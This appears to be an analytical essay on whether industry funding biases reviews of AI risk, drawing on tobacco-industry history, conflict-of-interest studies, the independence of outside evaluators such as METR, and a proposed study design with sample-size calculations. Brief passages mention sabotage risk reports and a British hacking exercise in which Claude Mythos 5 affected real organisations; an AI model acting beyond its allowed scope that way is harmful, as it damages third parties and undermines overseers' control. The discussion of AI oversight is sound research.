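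Cigarette makers wanted to look responsible too, but they still needed favorable research findings. In 1954 they ran a full-page statement in over 400 newspapers, accepting "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility".

### Donors who worry about AI

Charities that study AI safety also need money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and research on whether AI is starting to improve itself. People who think the dangers of AI are imaginary are unlikely to fund this work, so donors may choose authors who are already worried, much as tobacco companies chose scientists who were already sceptical. An organisation set up to study a danger also has a reason to avoid concluding that the danger is negligible, since its donors might then give their money elsewhere.

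METR's record doesn't neatly fit this argument from motive. METR has agreed with Anthropic three times that a particular risk from Anthropic's models was low. But METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do its work, so it has incentives both to agree and to be alarmed. Nobody can tell from the conclusions alone whether these incentives cancelled out or had no effect.

Some donors also have ties to the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report in *The Intercept* that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, received advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. Companies also pay for criticism of their competitors. Google once dismissed a campaign group's work because Oracle, a rival, had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla observe that in doing so, Google accepted that funding can distort research.

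### Why a single yes-or-no tie fails

Classifying reviews only by whether industry funded them can hide a link between funding and conclusions. Mandrioli and colleagues collected eight industry-funded reviews of artificially sweetened drinks. The four funded by sweetener companies were favourable to the drinks, and the four funded by their competitors were not. A yes-or-no classification would pool all eight, so 50% would be favourable, compared with 15 of the 23 other reviews (65%), and funding would seem to make little difference.

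Reviews of AI risk could produce the same false result. The group with ties would include both employees of a company that wants lighter regulation and employees of a company that profits from alarm. Counting donors' grants as ties would add authors whose funders are worried about catastrophe. If those grants were left out, the same authors would be in the comparison group, which would then look more alarmed than researchers with no stake in the answer.

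Authors can also have different kinds of financial ties. A salary is the easiest to find, because authors usually list their employer under their name. Equity is harder to find and may matter more, because an author who owns shares or options gains when the company's value rises and may keep them after leaving the job. Grants pay for students and equipment, and a professor who loses one may have to drop a project.

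Computing credits let researchers use a company's machines for free, so a valuable gift may never appear as a payment. Access to a company's models or data can be worth more than money, since a scientist may have no other way to do the research. A doctoral student who hopes to work at an AI company has nothing to disclose but still has a reason to avoid offending it.

### How common company ties are

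Abdalla and Abdalla made the best-known count, though it is now dated. They checked the funding of computer science faculty at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). Among those whose funding they could establish, 52% (77 of 149) had at some point received grants or awards from a large technology company. Including former jobs and funding for graduate study raised the figure to 84%. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI since 2015, this broader figure was 97% (32 of 33).

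These percentages leave out everyone whose funding was unknown. There were 49 authors on AI ethics, so between 65% and 98% had some tie, depending on the 16 missing cases. The true figure is probably below 97%, because a single Google award on a professor's web page was enough to record a tie, but the Abdallas could record no tie only if the professor had published enough information to rule ties out. The definition was also very broad. Even an internship long ago counted, though the Abdallas noted that this need not have consciously affected anyone's research.

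Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019. Of the papers whose authors had only academic affiliations, 15–20% acknowledged a company. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained a conflict of interest statement.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. At least one author was affiliated with a company in 27.65% of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.7% had no academic authors, so most papers with company ties were collaborations with academics. The study counted only printed affiliations, so it missed grants and shares. The field's main professional association still did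 not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

The most thorough recent search for undisclosed ties covers social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their employees within the period that each journal's disclosure policy covered. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

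Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and some authors may not have thought a joint paper with a Google employee was a competing interest. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues probably missed many financial ties. When they compared public records with the CVs of academics who had edited the articles, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded these editors. They also could not detect most shares, gifts or consulting.

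Their earlier article, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), gives a rougher sign of the same problem. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received grants or fellowships from the company, but a database search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. The gap does not measure how many ties were hidden, because some recipients may have published nothing and others several papers.

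None of these studies covered AI risk reviews. Judging by their results, ties are probably common among people who write such reviews, and disclosures would probably miss many of those ties, but the actual rate could be quite different.

### Five of seventeen authors

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and 16 others published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reported that five of the 17 had undisclosed affiliations with companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and Together.ai.

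The article's authors added a disclaimer in October 2024 saying that several of them had "unlisted affiliations" besides their universities and that the article reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that this still did not disclose the conflicts, because it named neither the people nor the companies. They are right. Listing five affiliations would have taken two lines, and readers can't judge an interest without knowing what it is.

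The case is good evidence that prominent authors leave out company ties, but poor evidence of whether those ties affect their arguments. Casper and colleagues identified no such affiliations for the other 12 authors, who signed the same text. The article was also not simply what a company would want, since by Casper and colleagues' account it called for incident reporting, for outside testing and for policymakers to look into transparency requirements. Casper and colleagues favour earlier regulation, so they had their own reasons to attack the article.

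The classification also depends heavily on the rule for joint papers. A study that counted an article as tied if any of its authors had ties would put all 17 people in the tied group.

### Who is left for the comparison group

Of the 106 reviews Barnes and Bero studied, 75 were by authors without known tobacco ties. If 97% of AI risk reviews were by authors with company ties, a sample of the same size would contain only about three by authors without them. Suppose one of those three called the risk low and the other two did not, while the 103 reviews by tied authors divided evenly. The 95% interval for the odds ratio would then run from about an eleventh of the estimate to 11 times the estimate, so the data would be consistent with almost any association, or with none.

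The 97% came from a very broad definition, so the shortage may be less severe. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties for only 21% of the 1,210 people who wrote the social media articles, but 49% of the articles had ties, because one tied author is enough for an article to count. If ties were spread randomly among authors, a three-author paper would have a 51% chance of including at least one tied author. A study could therefore find more untied reviews by focusing on those with a single author.

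These authors might still be a poor match for the others. In the social media study, authors with three or more of the articles were likely to have ties, and those with six or more almost always did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether success attracted companies or companies helped people succeed. Either way, comparing tied and untied authors would partly mean comparing well-known scientists with lesser-known ones. Readers would probably also see more of the tied authors' work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found this advantage in citations across a set of about 49,800 AI papers.

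If access to models counts as a tie to industry, few AI researchers are without one. For *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues sampled 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing. Of these, 44 had an author from a company, but 87 used a pre-trained model, meaning one that someone else had already trained on large amounts of data. Companies had made nearly all of these models. Anyone can download some of them, and using one of those creates no obligation to its maker. But a company can refuse future access to a scientist who needs special permission to test an unreleased model.

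Even the industry's critics have ties of some kind. Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google and received funding from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. The social media study has four authors, two of whom belong to a research centre that has received funding and computing credits from Microsoft. They disclosed this, and few people would think it makes them sympathetic to the industry. But a strict enough definition of industry ties would put them in the same group as Meta's employees.

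The effect of industry ties was easier to test in the tobacco study, because a doctor could know a great deal about lung cancer without dealing with a cigarette company. But the people who know most about the newest AI models either work for the companies that build them or have those companies' permission to examine them.

### How independent the outside evaluators are

Outside evaluators are the obvious candidates for an independent group, and the companies have recently given them more access. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before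 its release, too late to observe problems that arise during training or internal use.

Anthropic announced an agreement in October 2026 that gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for those two organisations.

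| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of part of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive unpublished evidence | Anthropic could redact anything not public; METR could say so |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can redact within narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say whether it thinks this justified |
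| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay; Apollo can explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Six weeks, mainly on OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. A right to ask for delays also matters more for these evaluations than it would have for research on tobacco smoke, because a report on an AI model can go out of date in a few weeks.

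Anthropic's written terms are stronger, but its heavy redactions to METR's November assessment show how much a company can remove without a veto. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, which went well beyond the narrow categories in the October announcement, perhaps because the two had agreed separate terms for that assessment. METR was at least free to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of Sullivan and Barlow's review of sudden infant death were not told that Philip Morris had commented on a draft.

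Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

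Gyges is right that METR does not meet the standard for auditors and that Anthropic can end the arrangement. That doesn't make METR's findings worthless, since it has repeatedly published serious criticism of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic itself says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team may meet the financial conditions, but they work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's laptops, so they clearly depend on it operationally. This access makes their judgement better informed, but it also gives them more to lose. Whether METR belongs in the comparison group depends on whether ties include access and friendship or only money.

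### The comparison between Big Tobacco and Big Tech

Some critics think the large technology companies have copied the tobacco industry. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding universities can serve the same four purposes for both industries: improving their image, gaining influence over universities' events and decisions, influencing what scientists study, and finding sympathetic academics. Casper and colleagues point to a habit of demanding more evidence to delay regulation. They print a statement by a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 next to a 2024 letter opposing an AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which.

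Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 article has the best evidence for the comparison with tobacco. It reports, for example, that four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy.

In another example, Meta's researchers used a lenient significance threshold (p below 0.1) when they reported that Facebook benefited people's well-being. In a study of the 2020 election by Meta and outside academics, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less often. The raw p value was 0.015, but correcting for testing many outcomes raised it to 0.076. The researchers called the result not significant, although it would have passed the threshold used for well-being. The correction was a respectable choice. The case therefore resembles the disputes over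 passive smoking, in which each decision was defensible but the decisions tended to favour one side.

Abdalla and Abdalla concede several weaknesses in their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much harder to show that an algorithm has damaged democracy than that a smoker has died. No lawsuit has opened technology companies' files as lawsuits opened the tobacco companies' files, so the Abdallas do not claim that technology companies set out to corrupt research. They admit they chose the comparison partly because tobacco provokes a "negative gut reaction" that makes readers take conflicts of interest seriously. This may persuade readers, but it may also lead them to think that the evidence about technology is as strong as the evidence about tobacco.

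The quotations that Casper and colleagues compare have a similar weakness. Both people who want to delay regulation and people who sincerely think the evidence is poor ask for more evidence. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based AI policy as one camp.

The comparison with tobacco has further problems for AI risk. The tobacco industry's scientists had privately concluded that Hirayama was right, whereas researchers at Anthropic and METR are very unsure what their evidence means. AI companies have also published some damaging facts about their products, such as Anthropic's account of how Claude Mythos 5 affected real organisations during a British government test. And much of the evidence of misconduct comes from social media companies, which may have quite different interests in the debate on AI catastrophe.

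AI companies do, though, have one power over research that cigarette makers lacked. Researchers need a company's consent to study its unreleased AI models or how it uses them internally. An observer of Meta's election project called a similar arrangement "independence by permission". Tobacco companies could pay for rival studies and attack the ones they disliked, but they could not stop scientists from counting lung cancers. Hirayama, for example, needed nothing from a tobacco company to do his study.

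## How to study funding and conclusions in AI risk reviews

Nobody appears to have tested whether the conclusions of AI risk reviews vary with their authors' funding. The closest studies measure other things. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared safety research from five AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that arise after release, such as bias. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) found that public funding was associated with slightly more use of AI models that anyone can download. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more industry ties than expected in research on people who share misinformation, and fewer in research on how the platforms work. Funding therefore seems to be associated with researchers'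 topics and tools, but these studies don't show whether it is associated with their conclusions.

### Choosing a question and finding the reviews

The study should start from one narrow question that a randomised trial will answer by a known date, such as whether the AI models available in a given month help beginners complete a named set of laboratory tasks. The researchers would collect only reviews written before the trial's results were published.

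Narrowing the question leaves fewer reviews to study, and there are already few. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review of the whole debate on existential risk from AI that drew on 81 peer-reviewed papers from two large indexes. A study of one question within that debate would also need company risk reports, think-tank papers and long online essays. No index covers all of these, so the researchers would have to list the websites they would search and set a cut-off date.

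AI tools can help find articles, but people should decide which ones count as reviews. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five tools to find articles on a weather pattern, 102 of which a human team had already collected. The best tool found 42 of the 102, and all five together found 57. With a university library login, two of them found 82 and 79. The tools were worse at judging relevance. Three tools that had the full text of all 102 articles recognised the 18 important ones, but they also classed as important 40% to 79% of the 84 that mentioned the pattern only in passing. In a study of AI risk reviews, that mistake would add many articles that mention catastrophe in only one sentence.

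Teimouri and colleagues publicly registered the plan for their meat study. An AI study should do the same before anyone reads the reviews' conclusions. Researchers who leave open four definitions of a tie, three ways of treating undecided reviews and two date ranges can make 24 different comparisons. If these were independent and funding made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result would be 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴). The comparisons overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above the 5% that readers would assume.

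### Grading the conclusions

Two people should independently grade each review's conclusion about AI risk on a five-point scale, from "clearly no" through "undecided" to "clearly yes". Many authors call an AI risk low without dismissing it, and a yes-or-no code would hide that. The researchers can merge categories later, but splitting them would mean rereading every review.

In *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening*, Raichand, Dunn and colleagues (2017) sorted conclusions into eight types, with separate types for "no evidence of harms" and "benefits outweigh harms", for example. They also graded conclusions about different age groups separately, since a reviewer may support screening at 60 and oppose it at 40. If an AI risk report covers several models or dangers, researchers need to grade its conclusions about each one separately too.

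Graders should record what an author reports about the evidence separately from the author's overall judgement. In 22 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks by authors with food industry ties, Mandrioli and colleagues classed the results as favourable in four and the conclusions as favourable in 18. Grading only the results would have missed most of the difference.

Hiding the authors' identities will be harder than it was in 1998, because a company's risk report contains many details about its own models. The graders could receive only the passages that state the conclusion, with neutral labels in place of company and model names. After grading each conclusion, they should guess who employs the author. If grades are harsher or kinder when the guess is correct, the masking has probably failed.

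Raters will disagree somewhat even in an established field. *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* reported a kappa of 0.59 for agreement on studies' conclusions, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A trial run on 20 or 30 reviews outside the study would show which grading rules need rewriting.

### Recording the ties

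Declarations are a poor basis for sorting reviews into tied and untied groups, but an outside search for ties can be inexpensive. Snellman, Carlberg and Olsson (2023), in *Conflict of interest and risk of bias in systematic reviews on methylphenidate*, used only open websites to look for company ties among the people who wrote 44 reviews of this drug for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Two searchers confirmed each author's identity on an employer's website, then checked LinkedIn, ResearchGate and the author's other publications from the three years before and after the review. Single meals did not count as ties. The searchers repeated the search for the seven reviews where they disagreed, then locked the results. They found company ties for eight of the 27 reviews whose authors had declared none.

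Snellman and colleagues coded an author as having no ties if they found none or were unsure. An AI study should keep a separate category for unknown ties and calculate the result twice, first counting all the unknowns as tied and then as untied. If the result changes, the researchers don't know enough about the ties to draw a conclusion.

The record of each tie should include its type, amount, start and end dates, and source. The reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is a useful starting point because it covers relatives who work for AI companies as well as the authors' own ties. The record should also include grants from donors who worry about AI. Someone who has not read the reviews should note which conclusion each funder would prefer, with "unclear" as an option.

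The funder's role also matters. Teimouri and colleagues found that only three of the 63 industry-funded meat studies declared an active role for the sponsor in design or analysis. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, its funder, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but did not influence the data or the reporting. This disclosure is more informative than the bank's name alone, though readers must rely on the researchers' account.

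At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), Adam Dunn, who worked on the mammography study, called for an open register of funding and conflicts of interest, organised by author. With it, new teams would not have to repeat the search.

### Comparing reviews that use the same evidence

The fairest comparison is between reviews that were published within a few months of each other and discuss the same evidence, such as the British hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real organisations. If authors with company ties more often call the result a configuration error and other authors more often call it a warning, they are interpreting the same evidence differently.

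An author can slant a review by choosing which evidence to include, so a study that compares only reviews with the same evidence will miss that kind of slant. The researchers should report the gap in conclusions both with and without matching the reviews by evidence. If the gap shrinks a lot after matching, that would suggest that the authors differ mainly in what they cite.

A study of AI risk reviews should also record authors' professions. For women aged 50 to 69, Raichand and colleagues classed seven of nine conclusions by clinicians as favourable to screening, but only three of 11 by other authors. People who build AI models may likewise judge risk differently from philosophers or economists, regardless of who pays them.

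### How many reviews the study needs

Suppose that 60% of reviews by authors with company ties call a risk low, compared with 40% of the others. The usual formula for the number of reviews needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.6 and 0.4. The 1.96 is the minimum number of standard errors a gap must be from zero to count as significant at the 5% level. If the true gap were exactly that size, about half of all studies would find a smaller one by chance. Adding 0.84 raises the power, the chance of detecting the gap, from 50% to 80%. The part in square brackets measures how much the shares vary by chance. The gap is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of reviews needed.

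For 60% against 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or 95 reviews per group after rounding up.

Hidden ties increase the number of reviews the study needs. Eight of 27 is 30%, so suppose that 30% of the supposedly untied AI reviews have hidden ties and that their authors conclude "low" as often as authors with open ties. The share of "low" conclusions in the supposedly untied group is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60%, or 46%. The visible gap falls from 20 points to 14, so the study needs 196 reviews per group. Mistakes in grading have a similar effect.

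| Assumption | Visible shares | Reviews per group |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 60% and 40% | 95 |
| Graders misclassify 10% of conclusions | 58% and 42% | 150 |
| 30% of "untied" reviews have hidden ties | 60% and 46% | 196 |
| 42% have hidden ties, as in the social media study | 60% and 48% | 286 |
| 30% have hidden ties and graders misclassify 10% | 58% and 47% | 309 |
| A gap as large as tobacco's | 94% and 13% | 3 |

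The formula is unreliable for very small groups. An exact calculation for the tobacco gap gives about seven reviews per group. An AI study could therefore detect a gap that large with almost any reasonable sample, but would need hundreds of reviews to detect a moderate gap.

Extra reviews by tied authors can only partly make up for a shortage of untied ones. With 60 untied reviews, the study would need about 219 tied ones to detect a difference between 60% and 40%. With 47 or fewer untied reviews, no number of tied ones would be enough, because the uncertainty in the untied group alone would be too great.

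The five-point scale recovers some of the lost ground. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, gives a version of the formula for average scores. Applied to two groups, it becomes:

n = 2 × (standard deviation)² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference in averages)²

If grades have a standard deviation of one point and the groups differ by half a point, each group needs 63 reviews. If the grades are bell-shaped, that difference puts 60% of one group and 40% of the other above the midpoint. Using the full scale cuts the sample by about a third compared with recording only which side of the midpoint each review falls on. The reduction would be a little smaller in practice because a five-point scale is coarse.

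### Designs that need no untied group

If nearly everyone who understands the newest models has some tie to their makers, researchers can compare texts or dates instead of people. The drafts of the sudden infant death review were informative because they allowed such a comparison. People writing AI risk reviews could deposit one draft before their funder reads it and another afterwards. Graders would receive both in random order, without knowing which came later.

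Any competent reader's comments can change a draft, so the study should also measure how drafts change after comments from people with no stake in the review's conclusion. If drafts become more reassuring only after the company comments, that is good evidence of influence. The likely weaknesses are that authors who expect interference may refuse to deposit drafts, and that a funder who knows about the study may comment by telephone to avoid leaving a written record.

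Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they become affiliated with a company. Suppose 40% of authors call a risk low before joining and 60% do afterward, because 30% switch to calling it low and 10% switch the other way. To detect this change, a study would need about 77 authors who each wrote a review before and after joining, instead of 190 reviews by different people.

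AI changes between an author's reviews before and after joining a company, so the author's opinion might have shifted anyway. To help account for this, researchers can compare people who joined in 2026 with those who join in 2027, until the second group joins too. At least two reviews from before each author joined would help show whether their view was already changing, since that may be why they took the job. New employees also see private evidence and may honestly change their minds. Researchers could check whether authors' views change back after they leave, although they would still know what they learned there.

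Forecasts can show which authors were wrong once the outcomes are known. Suppose authors with company ties forecast 50 worrying events, each with a deadline, such as a model passing a named hacking test by June. They give these events an average chance of 20%, and 35% of them happen. Those authors were too reassuring by 15 points. If their forecasts had been right on average, chance would typically have moved the result by no more than about six points. This test doesn't need a comparison group of authors without company ties, because it compares the forecasts with what happened.

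This calculation assumes that the 50 questions are independent, but AI questions often aren't. One unexpectedly capable model could settle a dozen of them in the same week. A panel that does not know the forecasts should therefore write questions that cover different abilities and dates.

### Language models as graders

Grading hundreds of reviews twice is slow, but language models can do some of the work. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) used a model to sort software engineering papers by fixed written rules. Two people and the model each sorted 88 papers into three categories by their approach to research. The two people agreed with each other on 86% of the papers, and the model agreed with them on 83% to 86%, so it was about as good as a third person on that task.

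AI risk reviews are probably harder to classify than reviews of passive smoking. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, had three models grade 6,858 quotations from cognitive scientists on a seven-band scale, according to whether the scientist thought the brain really performs a certain kind of calculation or only found the mathematics useful. The models' agreement was high overall, at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.14 for quotations in the three middle bands. Part of that drop occurs because this measure falls when the texts being compared are similar. Still, a conclusion such as "low, but not fully negligible" would belong in the middle bands, where mistakes would matter most.

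Kucuk and colleagues also found that some early instructions to the models included hints about which answer would be most common. Removing the hints lowered the agreement score slightly, which suggests that they had produced some of the earlier agreement. Anyone grading AI risk reviews should keep the expected result out of the instructions.

Models used as raters need the same masking as people, and the filenames should be masked too. Popov asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to grade the writing in identical texts under different filenames. The average effects were mostly small, around 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten, but in one case the grades for a single text differed by 0.85 points. The direction varied from text to text, so subtracting an average bias would not fix the problem. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that models acting as peer reviewers rated the same paper differently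 depending on the author's stated institution.

The companies that make the models also have a stake in the answers. Popov found no consistent preference for texts labelled with the grading model's own family, but the texts were on harmless subjects such as junior chess in Wales, so a Claude model should not be the only grader of Anthropic's risk report. It would be safer to use models from several developers and have people grade a random sample. People should also read every review on which the models disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts on which the models disagreed little, but only 60% of the time on texts on which they disagreed a lot. Some of the reviews on which the models disagree may have no clear conclusion.

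Language models are already useful for extracting declared ties. DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, tested one on 2,046 studies of three possible causes of cancer. When it identified a study as company-funded, it was almost always right, but it made more mistakes about individual authors' ties. DeBono and colleagues did not measure how many declared ties the model missed, and it could not find undeclared ones. People also had to decide which organisations were funded by industry, because names like "Benzene Health Research Consortium" did not make clear who funded them. The name of the tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research would have caused the same problem.

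### What the results would mean

A gap between tied and untied authors would establish an association and little more. The other designs help to explain it.

| Result | Most likely explanation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts move towards the funder's position after its comments, but not after other readers' comments | Influence | The funder knew something the other readers did not |
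| Authors' conclusions change after the funding starts and change back after it ends | Influence | Evidence that authors could see only while employed |
| Authors held the same view before the funding and keep it afterwards | Selection | Authors hoped for funding when they wrote the earlier reviews |
| The gap disappears among reviews from the same months that use the same evidence | Neither: the reviewers had different evidence | The funder affected which evidence they used |

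Influence and selection can also occur together. A company might hire people who are already fairly relaxed about AI, and they might then become a little more relaxed. In that case, the gap before the funding measures selection, and influence can account for at most the extra change afterwards.

A finding of no gap between reviews with and without industry ties would be easy to misread. With 30 reviews per group, a study would miss a true difference of 60% against 40% about two times in three. Undisclosed ties could also hide a gap, as could combining funders who want opposite answers. And if almost every AI reviewer calls this month's models low-risk, company money can hardly make the reviews more reassuring. Similarly, *The Influence of Industry Affiliation on Randomized Controlled Trials of Platelet-Rich Plasma* found no association between industry ties and conclusions about a treatment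 for arthritic knees, but most of the trials were favourable or found the treatment no worse than the alternatives.

Funding might also affect which reviews exist. A company can leave an awkward question unstudied or an unwelcome report unpublished, and the remaining reviews could then show no link between funding and conclusions.

To claim that funding makes no important difference, the researchers would have to decide in advance how large a gap they would still consider unimportant. If they choose 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely between −10 and +10. They would need about 526 reviews per group to have an 80% chance of achieving that if there is truly no gap and about half of all reviews call the risk low. That is more than five times the number they would need to detect a gap of 20 points.
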